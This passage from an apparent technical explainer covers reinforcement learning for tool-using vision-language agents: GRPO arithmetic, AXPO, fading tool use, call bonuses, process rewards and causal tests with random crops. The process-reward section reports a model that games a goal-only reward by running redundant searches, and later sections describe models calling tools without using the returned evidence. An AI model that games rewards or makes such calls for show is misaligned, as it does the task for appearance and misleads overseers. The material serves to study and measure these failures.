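In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) used this recipe on three sizes of Qwen3-VL-Thinking, with tools for running Python, searching the web and zooming in on images. A larger model from the same family wrote the example trajectories, and the researchers kept 64,274 that reached the right answer. Only about a quarter of these contain a tool call; the rest answer without one.

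Fine-tuning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L = -\sum_{k \in M} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k}),$$

where $y_k$ is the $k$-th token of the example and $M$ is the set of tokens that the teacher model wrote. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11.

The examples contain the teacher's mistakes but not the student's. If the student draws a crop box slightly too far left, it has to continue from a history that no example covered. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, so its training also includes situations like that.

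For the second stage, Kang and colleagues filtered questions by difficulty, dropping those that the fine-tuned model solved in all four tries and those that the teacher failed in all four. They added 22,000 hard questions from another collection to the remaining 15,591. The table gives average accuracy (%) on nine benchmarks with tools available.

| Training | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
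| None | 35.6 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.4 | 53.6 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 46.2 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Both | 50.7 | 58.8 | 60.5 |

Skipping the examples had unpredictable effects on tool use. After reinforcement learning alone, the 4B model called a tool in 37.5 per cent of its test attempts, down from 64.9, and its score on MMSearch fell from 37.8 to 23.8 per cent. The 2B model instead called a tool in almost every attempt.

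### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The usual algorithm for the second stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same question several times, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt by comparing it with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

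Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2}{8}} \approx 0.433.$$

Each success gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx 1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, so GRPO gives rare successes more weight. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal.

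Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the updated weights divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1 - \epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1 + \epsilon_{\text{high}})\, A\big),$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. Kang and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.4. If a token had a probability of 0.10 in a successful attempt, the model gains nothing in that update from raising it above 0.14. In a failed attempt, it gains nothing from lowering it below 0.08. This prevents a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once.

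Because the whole attempt gets a single score, a decisive crop and a pointless one in the same successful attempt get equal credit. If an arithmetic error follows a good crop, both get the same penalty.

### Why tool output is left out of the loss

A trajectory also contains text that the model didn't write, such as search results. In the notation of the agent loop, the probability of a whole trajectory is

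$$P(\tau) = \pi_\theta(Y \mid h_{n+1}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(T_i \mid h_i)\; \mathcal{E}(O_i \mid h_i, T_i).$$

Training needs the gradient of the logarithm of this probability, which is the direction in which to change the weights. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the tools, $\mathcal{E}$, don't contain $\theta$. Changing the model's weights doesn't change what a search engine returns for a given query, so those terms drop out:

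$$\nabla_\theta \log P(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid h_{n+1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(T_i \mid h_i)$$

The training software marks each token with a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if a tool returned it, and only the tokens marked 1 count towards the loss. If the tool's tokens counted too, a successful search would train the model to reproduce the web page. A query might have 20 tokens and the page 2,000, so the page would account for most of the update. The model might also learn to invent search results instead of waiting for the tool. The returned text still affects training, because the model reads it before writing the next step.

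### When every tool call fails

In the runs by Kang and colleagues, the model called a tool in only 20 to 35 per cent of its attempts during reinforcement learning. On about 40 per cent of the questions where it tried a tool, all its attempts with tools failed. The equivalent figure for attempts without tools was about 25 per cent.

Suppose that, in the group of eight above, two attempts zoomed in and failed, and both successful attempts used no tools. The zoom calls get an advantage of −0.58, so the model becomes less likely to zoom, even if zooming was the right idea and the box just missed the sign.

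Kang and colleagues attribute the difference between 40 and 25 per cent to tool calls being more fragile than reasoning. Some of the difference could come from the groups being different sizes. If every attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, two attempts would both fail 25 per cent of the time, but six would all fail less than 2 per cent of the time. Whatever the cause, the model gets no positive signal for calling a tool on these questions.

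When every tool-using attempt on a question has failed, AXPO keeps the reasoning before a tool call and has the model write the call and everything after it four more times. It starts with the calls in which the model had the least confidence. The new versions form their own group for computing advantages, and the saved reasoning gets credit if at least one new version succeeds.

Suppose the model uses a tool in 30 per cent of its attempts and 20 per cent of those succeed. The chance of at least one successful tool use in four fresh attempts is

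$$1 - (1 - 0.3 \times 0.2)^4 \approx 0.22.$$

If all four start from a point where the model has already begun a tool call, the chance rises to $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59$. This assumes the saved reasoning is of average quality, which is generous for reasoning taken from a failed attempt. But restarting is still better in this example if each new version has more than a 6 per cent chance of success.

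AXPO raised the 8B model's average from 60.5 to 62.3 per cent, and the smaller models gained 1.1 and 1.4 points. The baseline had the same fine-tuned starting point, questions and settings, although AXPO could use up to 25 per cent more attempts. The extra attempts don't seem to explain the gain. On four of the benchmarks, doubling the number of attempts under plain GRPO raised the average only from 51.9 to 52.4 per cent, while AXPO reached 53.9. The gains are still small enough that repeated training runs would be useful. Kang and colleagues repeated the evaluations, but this can't show how much a second trained model would differ from the first.

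### Tool use that fades

Models can also stop using a tool they have learned to use. *Diversity Over Frequency* started from Mini-o3, which had learned to zoom, and trained it on 1,200 questions about spatial relationships, such as which of two objects is higher. Accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of such questions, was 54.5 per cent before this training. The table shows the results of five versions of the training.

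| Training | Attempts that zoomed, by the end (per cent) | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 2 | 59.2 |
| Tools banned | 0 | 58.1 |
| Bonus for using a tool | 100 | 59.9 |
| Entropy term | 3 | 62.9 |
| Entropy term, tools banned | 0 | 57.8 |

With plain reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model zoomed in fell from about 20 per cent to 2 per cent, while accuracy rose by almost five points. Tool use also declined on a larger set of 6,000 questions. Running out of turns, which is more likely in the longer attempts that use tools, probably doesn't explain the decline, because this training left out attempts that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as wrong.

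GRPO should make zooming rarer when attempts that zoom succeed less often than attempts on the same question that don't, because the zooming attempts then have a negative average advantage. The effect should therefore depend on the questions. In the runs by Kang and colleagues, which included search questions, tool use stayed roughly level under plain GRPO. The text-only search agent studied by Chen, Zong and colleagues made more calls as training went on.

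Fading saves time and money if the model no longer needs the tool, but the model may lose a skill it will need on other images. After plain reinforcement learning, the model's score on a second spatial test, CV-Bench-3D, fell from 77.6 to 76.7 per cent.

*Diversity Over Frequency* argues that early tool use helps the model learn and can then be removed. Plain training and training without tools differed by 1.1 points, which is weak evidence for this because two training runs could easily differ that much by chance. With the entropy term, access to the tool added about five points, which is stronger evidence.

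### Paying for calls

One response to fading is to reward the model for using tools. The bonus in the table, copied from DeepEyes, goes only to attempts that use a tool and answer correctly. The model learned to use the zoom tool in every attempt but scored only 0.7 points higher than with plain training, and its score on CV-Bench-3D fell to 74.5 per cent. A bonus modelled on the one in Pixel Reasoner, which stops once the model uses the tool often enough on a question, followed the same trend.

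Part of the problem is how GRPO treats a bonus. Suppose all eight attempts are correct and two of them zoomed. Without a bonus, the group provides no signal. With a bonus of $b$, two attempts get $1 + b$ and six get 1. The mean is $1 + 0.25b$ and the standard deviation is $0.433b$, so the advantage of the attempts that zoomed is

$$\frac{(1 + b) - (1 + 0.25b)}{0.433b} \approx 1.73.$$

The size of the bonus cancels out, so even a tiny bonus pushes the model towards a needless zoom as strongly as the outcome reward pushed it towards the two correct answers in the first example.

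The extra calls also mostly cropped the same parts of the image again. Midway through training, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one without it. The study measured how much the crops for a question overlapped by dividing the area shared by two boxes by the total area they covered. The average overlap was 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 without it.

Kang and colleagues also tested a bonus against a matched baseline and found that it lowered average accuracy on four benchmarks from 51.9 to 50.8 per cent. A penalty for tool calls lowered it further, to 46.0 per cent.

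The entropy term in the table rewards variety instead. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one. If the average entropy $H$ falls below 0.9, training adds a reward for entropy with weight

$$\lambda = 0.03 \times (0.9 - H).$$

At or above 0.9, the weight is zero. Adjusting the weight matters because a fixed one either had no effect or, when too large, could make the model mix languages or repeat itself. With the adjustable weight, the overlap between crops fell to 0.494 and accuracy reached 62.9 per cent, although the model still nearly stopped zooming by the end.

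All five versions started from the same model and used the same questions. The 62.9 per cent is the best score the run reached on the benchmark during training, so it slightly overstates the model's performance. A repeat on medical images, with a different model and a wider set of tools, produced the same order: 46.34 per cent for plain training, 47.23 with a bonus and 48.78 with the entropy term.

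### Paying for evidence

A process reward can score the purpose of each tool call and what the model got from it. Long and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro list the necessary steps for each training question, based on early attempts by the model being trained. Each step has a goal, a suitable tool and the information the model should find. During training, a second model uses this list, which the model being trained never sees, to judge whether each call aimed at one of the goals and whether the next piece of reasoning contained the information.

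For a question with $N$ necessary steps, the process reward is

$$R = \frac{0.7\,H_{\text{info}} + 0.3\,H_{\text{goal}} - 0.3\,M - 0.1\,D}{N},$$

where $H_{\text{info}}$ counts the pieces of information found, $H_{\text{goal}}$ the goals attempted, $M$ the calls that matched no goal and $D$ the repeated calls for the same goal. Training multiplies $R$ by 0.5 and adds it to the rewards for a correct answer and correct format.

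The concert question has three necessary steps: read the tour's name, find the date and find the opening act. Suppose the agent completes all three but needs two image searches to find the date and also crops an irrelevant part of the stage. It gets

$$\frac{0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 3 - 0.3 - 0.1}{3} \approx 0.87,$$

compared with 1 for an agent that needed only three calls. A second try is still worthwhile if it has a reasonable chance, because it costs 0.1 and earns 0.7 if it succeeds. It pays on average when the chance of success is above one in seven.

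The model trained with this reward averaged 69.69 per cent on seven benchmarks and made 1.55 calls per question. A baseline trained without the process reward scored 69.63 per cent and made 3.11 calls. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the baseline was trained on 3,859 examples and the other model on 7,774. Long and colleagues present the baseline only as a diagnostic.

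A matched comparison used a process reward that counted only goals, with no credit for finding information and no penalty for repeats. That model averaged 5.36 calls and scored 55.49 per cent. During training, its process reward rose while its answers got worse, so it had learned to collect the reward without solving the questions. In one example, its first search returned the Nintendo Switch release date of the game *Stray*, and it then ran eight more searches for the same date. The model with the full reward answered after one search.

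This comparison shows that a careless process reward can do a lot of damage, but not that the full version beats an outcome reward. The full version also needs a stronger model to write the steps and a judge to score every call, which makes training more expensive.

### Choosing better examples

Other researchers try to fix the problem in the first stage. A strong teacher model may call a tool because its prompt encourages it to, even when it could answer the question without one. Because the answer is correct, the trajectory passes the usual filter, and the student learns to make unnecessary calls.

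In *OpenVisTool*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the teacher's observations helped a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model first answered every question four times without tools, and they kept the questions it got right at most twice. A teacher model then answered these using tools. The smaller model tried each question four more times, given the teacher's tool calls and observations but not its reasoning or answer. They kept the teacher's trajectory if its answer was correct and the smaller model's success rate had risen by at least 0.25.

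With four tries, a rise of 0.25 is one extra success, which can easily be luck. Suppose the smaller model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each try, with or without the observations. If it got at most two tries right in the first round, it has about a 51 per cent chance of doing better in the second, and in that case the useless trajectory would pass. The test should still remove many bad examples, but many others will pass.

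The resulting dataset has about 42,000 trajectories, covering charts, tables, finding items on a screen, visual search and rebuilding web pages as code. Fine-tuning on them, with no reinforcement learning, raised Qwen3.5-9B's average on a new benchmark from 32.1 to 45.8 per cent with tools. Part of that gain comes from the benchmark, because Xiang and colleagues chose chart and table questions that tools had clearly helped at least one of three strong models answer.

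With the same training budget, a model trained on trajectories filtered only for correct answers scored 1.7 points lower, and one trained on trajectories filtered only for helpful observations scored 3.4 points lower. So adding the new test to the usual filter helps, but most of the improvement would have come without it. All three models beat one trained on worked answers to the same questions without tools, which suggests that the tool calls in the examples mattered.

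### Practising the tools themselves

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* proposes ToolsRL, a method that teaches a model to use tools before training it on the task. The first stage of reinforcement learning rewards the model only for correctly using simple tools, such as zooming, rotating and drawing. The second stage rewards it for correct answers and lets it use the tools freely.

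Direct supervision suits tools whose correct use is known in advance. If a developer rotates an upright photo by 40 degrees, the model should rotate it back by 40 degrees, and if an object in a photo is labelled, the label gives a target for zooming. This could help with the rotation angles that Thyme's developers found hard to teach. Direct supervision is much harder to apply to web search, because many queries can find the same page.

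Training a model on only one kind of task can also make it worse at others. When Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B only on visual search, its score for rebuilding web pages fell from 42.0 to 21.6. They suggest the model had learned to crop small regions repeatedly, which doesn't work well when the layout of the whole page matters. Training on all five kinds of task gave a higher average score than training on any one of them, though the mixture also contained more examples.

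Large training environments offer that variety for reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Reasoning in VLMs* (2025), Lu, Xu and colleagues present VISTA-Gym, which combines seven kinds of task from 13 datasets. It gives the model one interface for all its visual tools, runs the calls and checks the answers. They report that their 8B model, VISTA-R1, beat other models of similar size by 9.51 to 18.72 per cent across 11 benchmarks. The models differed in training data and methods as well as environment, so the comparison can't isolate the environment's effect.

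## Calling a tool and using what it returns

An agent can call a tool and then ignore the result. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked DeepEyes what material a glove in a photo was made of. The model guessed rubber and called its zoom tool to confirm. The researchers replaced the enlarged image of the glove with random coloured pixels, but DeepEyes still wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber.

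People easily confuse three claims about an agentic vision-language model: that it calls a tool, that it scores higher when tools are available, and that the tool's output changes its answer.

A model can call a tool without scoring any higher. On V\*, DeepEyes zoomed in about once per question and scored 83.3 per cent, the same as without the zoom tool.

A model can also score higher with tools without relying on what they return. Thyme scored 80.2 per cent on V\* without tools and 83.2 with them, but it made only about one call for every ten questions. When Wang and colleagues replaced its crops with random parts of the photo, it still scored 82.2. The remaining gain may come from the prompt, because the model got its official prompt with tools and a short general one without them. It may also be chance, since three points on V\* is about six questions.

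Finally, a returned image can change answers without raising the score, for instance if it corrects one answer and spoils another.

### Four ways tools change a score

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested the same model on every question twice, once without tools and once with a crop tool available. They call the two scores tool-free and tool-available accuracy, and split the difference between them into four parts.

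Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right without tools. With the tool available, the results might look like this:

| Without the tool | With the tool available | Questions | Answers that change | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Calls it | 25 | 10 become right | Call gain |
| Wrong | Doesn't call it | 15 | 3 become right | Schema gain |
| Right | Calls it | 20 | 4 become wrong | Call harm |
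| Right | Doesn't call it | 40 | 2 become wrong | Schema harm |

The gap is

$$G = 10 + 3 - 4 - 2 = 7,$$

so accuracy rises from 60 to 67 per cent. A model with a call gain of 7 and zeros elsewhere would have the same gap, although its tool never did any damage.

The two schema terms cover questions on which the model never called the tool but still changed its answer. The schema is part of the prompt, and a longer prompt can distract the model. Ma and colleagues also showed models the schema but forbade calls. Before any further training, this lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and by 13.0 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

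Each of the four terms is a product of three numbers. If $F$ is the set of questions the model fails without tools and $c$ means that it calls the tool, then

$$\text{call gain} = P(F)\; P(c \mid F)\; P(\text{right} \mid c, F) = 0.40 \times 0.625 \times 0.40 = 0.10.$$

This helps explain why call gain can fall during training. If the model learns to answer more questions without tools, $F$ shrinks and the tool has fewer failures to correct, even if the model uses it as well as before.

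Call gain doesn't prove that the crop corrected the answer, because the model might have changed its answer anyway. Ma and colleagues therefore examined 269 cases of call gain after training. Human annotators and Gemini 3 Pro both judged the crop helpful in 93.0 per cent of Qwen3-VL's cases but only 63.4 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's. These judges could see whether a crop showed the right thing, but not whether the model had used it.

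### What training with a crop tool changed

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with GRPO and a plain outcome reward on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images. Qwen3-VL had learned to crop before its release, while Qwen2.5-VL had no explicit training with the cropping tool. At regular points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks, including V\*. The table gives average accuracy (%).

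| Model | Tool-free, before | Tool-free, after | Tool-available, before | Tool-available, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 | 63.4 | 41.9 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 69.3 | 61.2 | 74.2 |

Both models improved by 15 points or more without the tool, even though they had trained with it. To measure the tool's share of the change, Ma and colleagues plotted two curves over the course of training: the change in tool-free accuracy and the change in the gap $G$. They then compared the areas between each curve and zero:

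$$S = \frac{B_{\text{tool}}}{B_{\text{free}} + B_{\text{tool}}}$$

The tool's share was 30 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL.

Qwen3-VL's benefit from the tool fell from about 8 points to 5. The areas include falls as well as rises, so the 22 per cent figure does not mean that tools produced that share of Qwen3-VL's improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap improved by about 8 points, but the tool had originally lowered its score by 6 points, so about three-quarters of that improvement only removed the initial harm.

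Ma and colleagues also trained both models for the same number of steps without any tools. When tested without tools, Qwen2.5-VL had an accuracy of 0.644 after this training and 0.636 after training with the crop tool. For Qwen3-VL, the accuracies were 0.678 and 0.681, respectively. Training with the crop tool therefore made almost no difference to how well the models answered without it.

These results measure what the training added, which is separate from how much the tool helps the trained model. After training, Qwen3-VL still scored 5 points higher with the crop tool than without it, and it had already learned to use the tool before the study began.

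The models mostly learned to avoid errors caused by the tool. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer without it, it got 39.8 per cent wrong before training and 4.4 per cent after. When it called the tool on questions it otherwise failed, its success rate rose only from 9.7 to 13.2 per cent. For Qwen3-VL, the error rate on the first kind of question fell from 15.7 to 6.8 per cent, and the success rate on the second fell from 41.1 to 36.6 per cent.

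The success rates slightly understate the benefit of training, because the questions that a better model still fails are harder. Among the questions that each model had failed at the start, the success rate of tool calls rose substantially. But some of those questions had become easy enough for the model to answer without a crop. On the ones it still couldn't answer without tools, the success rate improved little.

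The researchers examined some of these persistent failures in Qwen2.5-VL by hand. The model also got 370 of them wrong with the tool available, and in 271 of those it hadn't called the tool. In a sample of 100 of the 271, it should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 cases where it did call the tool, it chose the wrong region in 52 and gave a wrong answer despite a good crop in 37. In the other 10, the relevant detail was still hard to see in the crop. If the sample is typical, missed calls account for about 60 per cent of the 370 failures. More calls would not necessarily have fixed them, because this model's calls rarely corrected a failure.

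A simple reward for calling the tool didn't solve the problem. It increased Qwen2.5-VL's call gain, but also its call harm.

### Replacing the crop

Comparing scores with and without tools can't reveal whether the model used the returned image. Wang and colleagues approach this with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it can affect. In the notation of the agent loop, the photo and question $(I, Q)$ can affect the answer $Y$ in three ways:

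- $(I, Q) \to Y$: the model answers from its first look at the photo.
- $(I, Q) \to T \to O \to Y$: the model calls a tool, the tool returns a crop, and the crop affects the answer.
- $(I, Q) \to T \to Y$: the act of calling affects the answer, whatever comes back. For example, writing "let me zoom in on the rubber glove" might make the model more confident that it is rubber.

To separate these, they changed one part of the process at a time. They turned the tool off, replaced every crop in a trajectory, or replaced a single crop and measured the immediate effect. Turning the tool off removes both routes through $T$, so it measures only their combined effect.

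When every crop was replaced, the model still chose a region but received a random part of the same photo, cut to the same shape. The table gives accuracy (%) on V\* and the average number of calls per question.

| Model | No tools | Real crops | Random crops | Calls, real crops | Calls, random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
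| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |

Random crops lowered Thyme's score by only 1.0 point, but we can learn little from this about whether it uses its crops, because it rarely made any. The DeepEyes result is more informative because the model cropped about once per question, and random crops didn't lower its score. Its crops may have added little because it already received most photos at full size.

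Mini-o3's score fell by 64.2 points, partly because the model ran out of calls. When it received the wrong part of the photo, it often detected the error and tried again. In the glove example, it wrote that it seemed to have missed the glove, then chose a different box. The harness kept returning random crops, and 84.8 per cent of Mini-o3's attempts reached the limit of 12 calls. Wang and colleagues counted attempts that ended without an answer as wrong.

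They then repeated the test but told each model to answer when it reached the limit. Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6 to 36.6 per cent, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 30.4 to 73.0. Missing answers therefore explain 42.6 points of Qwen3-VL-8B's original 60.7-point drop, but only 13.0 of Mini-o3's 64.2.

Even the rest of the drop overstates how much the real crops helped. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2 per cent without tools, and real crops added 6.9 points. With random crops and a forced answer, it lost 18.1 points and ended up well below its tool-free score. The random crops must have misled or distracted it as well as depriving it of useful ones. The test is still good evidence that Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models respond to what the tool returns.

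Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8 per cent when plain black images replaced the tool's output, about twice its score with random crops. In one case, the model output an apology for a technical problem with the image and went back to the original photo. A random crop looks like a real result, so the model is less likely to disregard it.

How much a model depends on its crops can also vary between benchmarks. With random crops, Pixel Reasoner lost only 2.1 points on V\*, but its score on MME-RealWorld-Lite, a larger set of questions about detailed real-world images, fell from 64.4 to 49.3 per cent, below the 54.4 per cent it scored without tools.

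### Measuring a single crop

Replacing every crop changes everything the model does afterwards. To isolate one crop, Wang and colleagues stopped the model partway through a multiple-choice question, inserted the marker that opens an answer, and read the probability it gave to each option. They recorded the gap

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{most likely wrong option}).$$

They did this before the tool call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop. Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is the difference between what the two crops did:

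$$\text{VEG}_i = (g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}) - (g_i^{\text{random}} - g_{i-1}) = g_i^{\text{real}} - g_i^{\text{random}}$$

Suppose the correct answer is rubber and, before the call, the model gives rubber a probability of 0.45 and leather 0.40, a gap of 0.05. With the real crop, the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.10, a gap of 0.75. With a random crop, they become 0.60 and 0.30, a gap of 0.30. The real crop raises the gap by 0.70 and the random crop raises it by 0.25, so the VEG is the difference, 0.45.

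The model wrote the same text before both crops, so the effect of making the call cancels out. The table shows the average change in the gap per call on V\*.

| Model | With real crop | With random crop | VEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes moved strongly towards the right answer after a call, but 87 per cent of that movement also happened with a random crop. Wang and colleagues attribute this 87 per cent to the call itself. Some of it could come from the measurement, because interrupting a model that is about to call a tool may not accurately show which answer it favours.

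Qwen3-VL-8B moved towards the right answer only when it received the right crop. It often called the tool when it hardly needed to. In 64 per cent of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95, and those crops had almost no effect. In the other calls, the average VEG was 0.55. Crops could also do harm, and in attempts that ended with a wrong answer, the average VEG was −0.20.

Mini-o3's useful crops tended to come early. Its average VEG was 0.104 for the first call on a question, 0.070 for the second and 0.011 from the fourth onwards. When it failed, it often adjusted the same small box by a few per cent instead of looking elsewhere.

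### Which attempts produce the gain

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to sort every attempt into one of four groups:

- "No-call" attempts didn't use the tool.
- "Calling without looking" covers attempts in which the gap was already above 0.95 before the first call, or in which no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- In "looking without planning", at least one crop helped, but the model kept calling after the gap had passed 0.95 or reached the call limit.
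- "Calibrated" attempts are the rest, in which a crop helped and the model stopped in time.

They then calculated how many points each group contributed to the difference between accuracy with and without tools. For example, calibrated attempts made up 20.9 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's total and were 36.2 points more accurate with tools, so they contributed $0.209 \times 36.2 \approx 7.6$ points. Each cell gives the group's share of attempts on V\*, with its contribution in brackets.

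| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 4.2% (−0.9) | 24.1% (+3.5) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 3.1% (−0.1) | 20.9% (+7.6) | +6.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 9.9% (+0.6) | 45.0% (+3.3) | +5.5 |

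Calibrated attempts were always a minority, but they produced most of the gain in every model that improved. Mini-o3's 3.3 points on V\* amount to only about six questions, but the pattern was similar on HR-Bench 4K, which has 800 questions. Calibrated attempts there contributed 3.4 of Mini-o3's 4.8 points and 4.4 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 5.0.

Calibrated attempts gained the most partly because of how they are defined. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, so an attempt can count as calibrated only if a crop moved the model in that direction.

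"Calling without looking" is also a misleading name for some of the attempts in this group. If an attempt's only crop pushed the model towards a wrong answer, its VEG is negative, so the rule puts it in this group even though the crop had an effect. Other attempts are included because the model was already nearly certain of the right answer. Cropping to double-check wastes time, but it doesn't mean the model would have ignored unexpected evidence.

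The name has some independent support. In about 58 per cent of these attempts, the final answer appeared in the model's reasoning before the first tool call, compared with about 28 per cent of calibrated attempts.

### Whether the written call does the work

If random crops barely affect some models, the benefit may come from the text of the tool call, as Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*. To request a crop, the model has to write what it is looking for and where, which could focus its reasoning even if no picture came back. They cite an earlier experiment in which replacing the crops with noise lowered accuracy on V\* by only 0.52 points, while corrupting the model's own text lowered it by about 13.

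Such tests have a weakness, because a model that has always received crops in training may behave oddly without them. Shao and colleagues avoided this by removing the images during training as well. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 65,000 trajectories from the DeepEyesV2 data. One received the returned images, and the other received a short note saying that the image had been skipped. The table compares both with the original model on V\* and on the average of six benchmarks.

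| Model | V\* (per cent) | Average (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, answering directly | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Original, with tools | 62.8 | 60.8 |
| Trained with returned images | 78.5 | 69.8 |
| Trained without returned images | 78.0 | 71.2 |

The version that never received cropped images did slightly better on average and took 29 per cent less time per question. This is good evidence that the returned images weren't necessary for this model on these benchmarks.

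This result is much weaker evidence that the written call helps. The original model did better than both trained versions when it answered the question directly. Training recovered most of the performance lost to the tool format, but neither kind of tool improved on direct answering, so there was no benefit to attribute to the text of the call.

Other results from the same study also count against the hypothesis. Shao and colleagues trained smaller versions with parts of the text removed and averaged their scores on three benchmarks. The version with the full text scored 73.1 per cent, the one with reasoning but no coordinates 66.3, and the one with coordinates but no reasoning 61.8. But a version with neither scored 71.6. They explain that this version had learned nothing about tools and answered directly instead. That is plausible, but including all the text still raised the average by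 only 1.5 points over including none.

Shao and colleagues also trained models on examples with shuffled coordinates, so each crop request named a region taken from another example. These models averaged 78.6 per cent, compared with 78.3 for models trained on correct coordinates. If the coordinates helped by directing the model to the right region, shuffling them should have lowered the score. Shao and colleagues suggest that simply having to name a region provides a useful structure. A version with no coordinates scored 77.9 per cent, so any such benefit was small here.

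In another test, Gemini 3 Flash tried to answer 1,000 of the training questions. It got 51.2 per cent right from the question alone, 73.5 per cent with the photo added, and 73.1 per cent when the photo was replaced by the written tool call and the reasoning before it. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that the text contains as much useful information as the picture. But a model that had seen the photo wrote that text, so it may already contain the answer. They checked the code that requests the crop and found the answer in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but they report no such check of the reasoning. The test also used the original photo rather than a crop returned by the tool.

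The VEG results test this more directly, because a random crop leaves the written call unchanged. If the text of the call causes the movement towards the right answer, that movement should occur with either crop. DeepEyes fits this prediction well, and Mini-o3 fits partly, since about 45 per cent of its movement also occurred with random crops. Qwen3-VL-8B doesn't fit, because its average movement was 0.001 with a random crop and 0.200 with the real one. The hypothesis could still hold only if the text helped Qwen3-VL and the random crop harmed it by almost exactly the same amount.

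Shao and colleagues left Qwen3-VL out of their main experiment because it had already trained with image tools. The hypothesis may therefore describe models that have learned the form of a tool call but get little from the result, rather than models that have learned to use the tool well.

How often a model calls a tool is a poor guide to whether it gets anything back. After reinforcement learning, the version trained without pictures still called its tools on about 75 per cent of questions, even though the tools never returned an image. The matching version with pictures stopped calling them altogether.

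### Larger models and the cause

The models in all three studies have between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the tests involve cropping. The studies don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 uses a crop. Measuring VEG requires next-token probabilities and control over what the tools return, and Wang and colleagues note that closed models such as o3 provide neither. But an outsider can often test a commercial model without those probabilities by supplying their own crop tool through the model's API, returning the wrong region and seeing whether the answer changes.

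Wang and colleagues suspect that the outcome reward causes much of the problem, because it doesn't favour a correct attempt that used its crop over one that ignored it. Testing this would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, which they haven't done. Ma and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation. Their models learned to avoid harmful crops, which lead to wrong answers and so lose the reward. The reward doesn't penalise a useless crop, or a missed call on a hard question if the model's other attempts also fail.

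### Search tools

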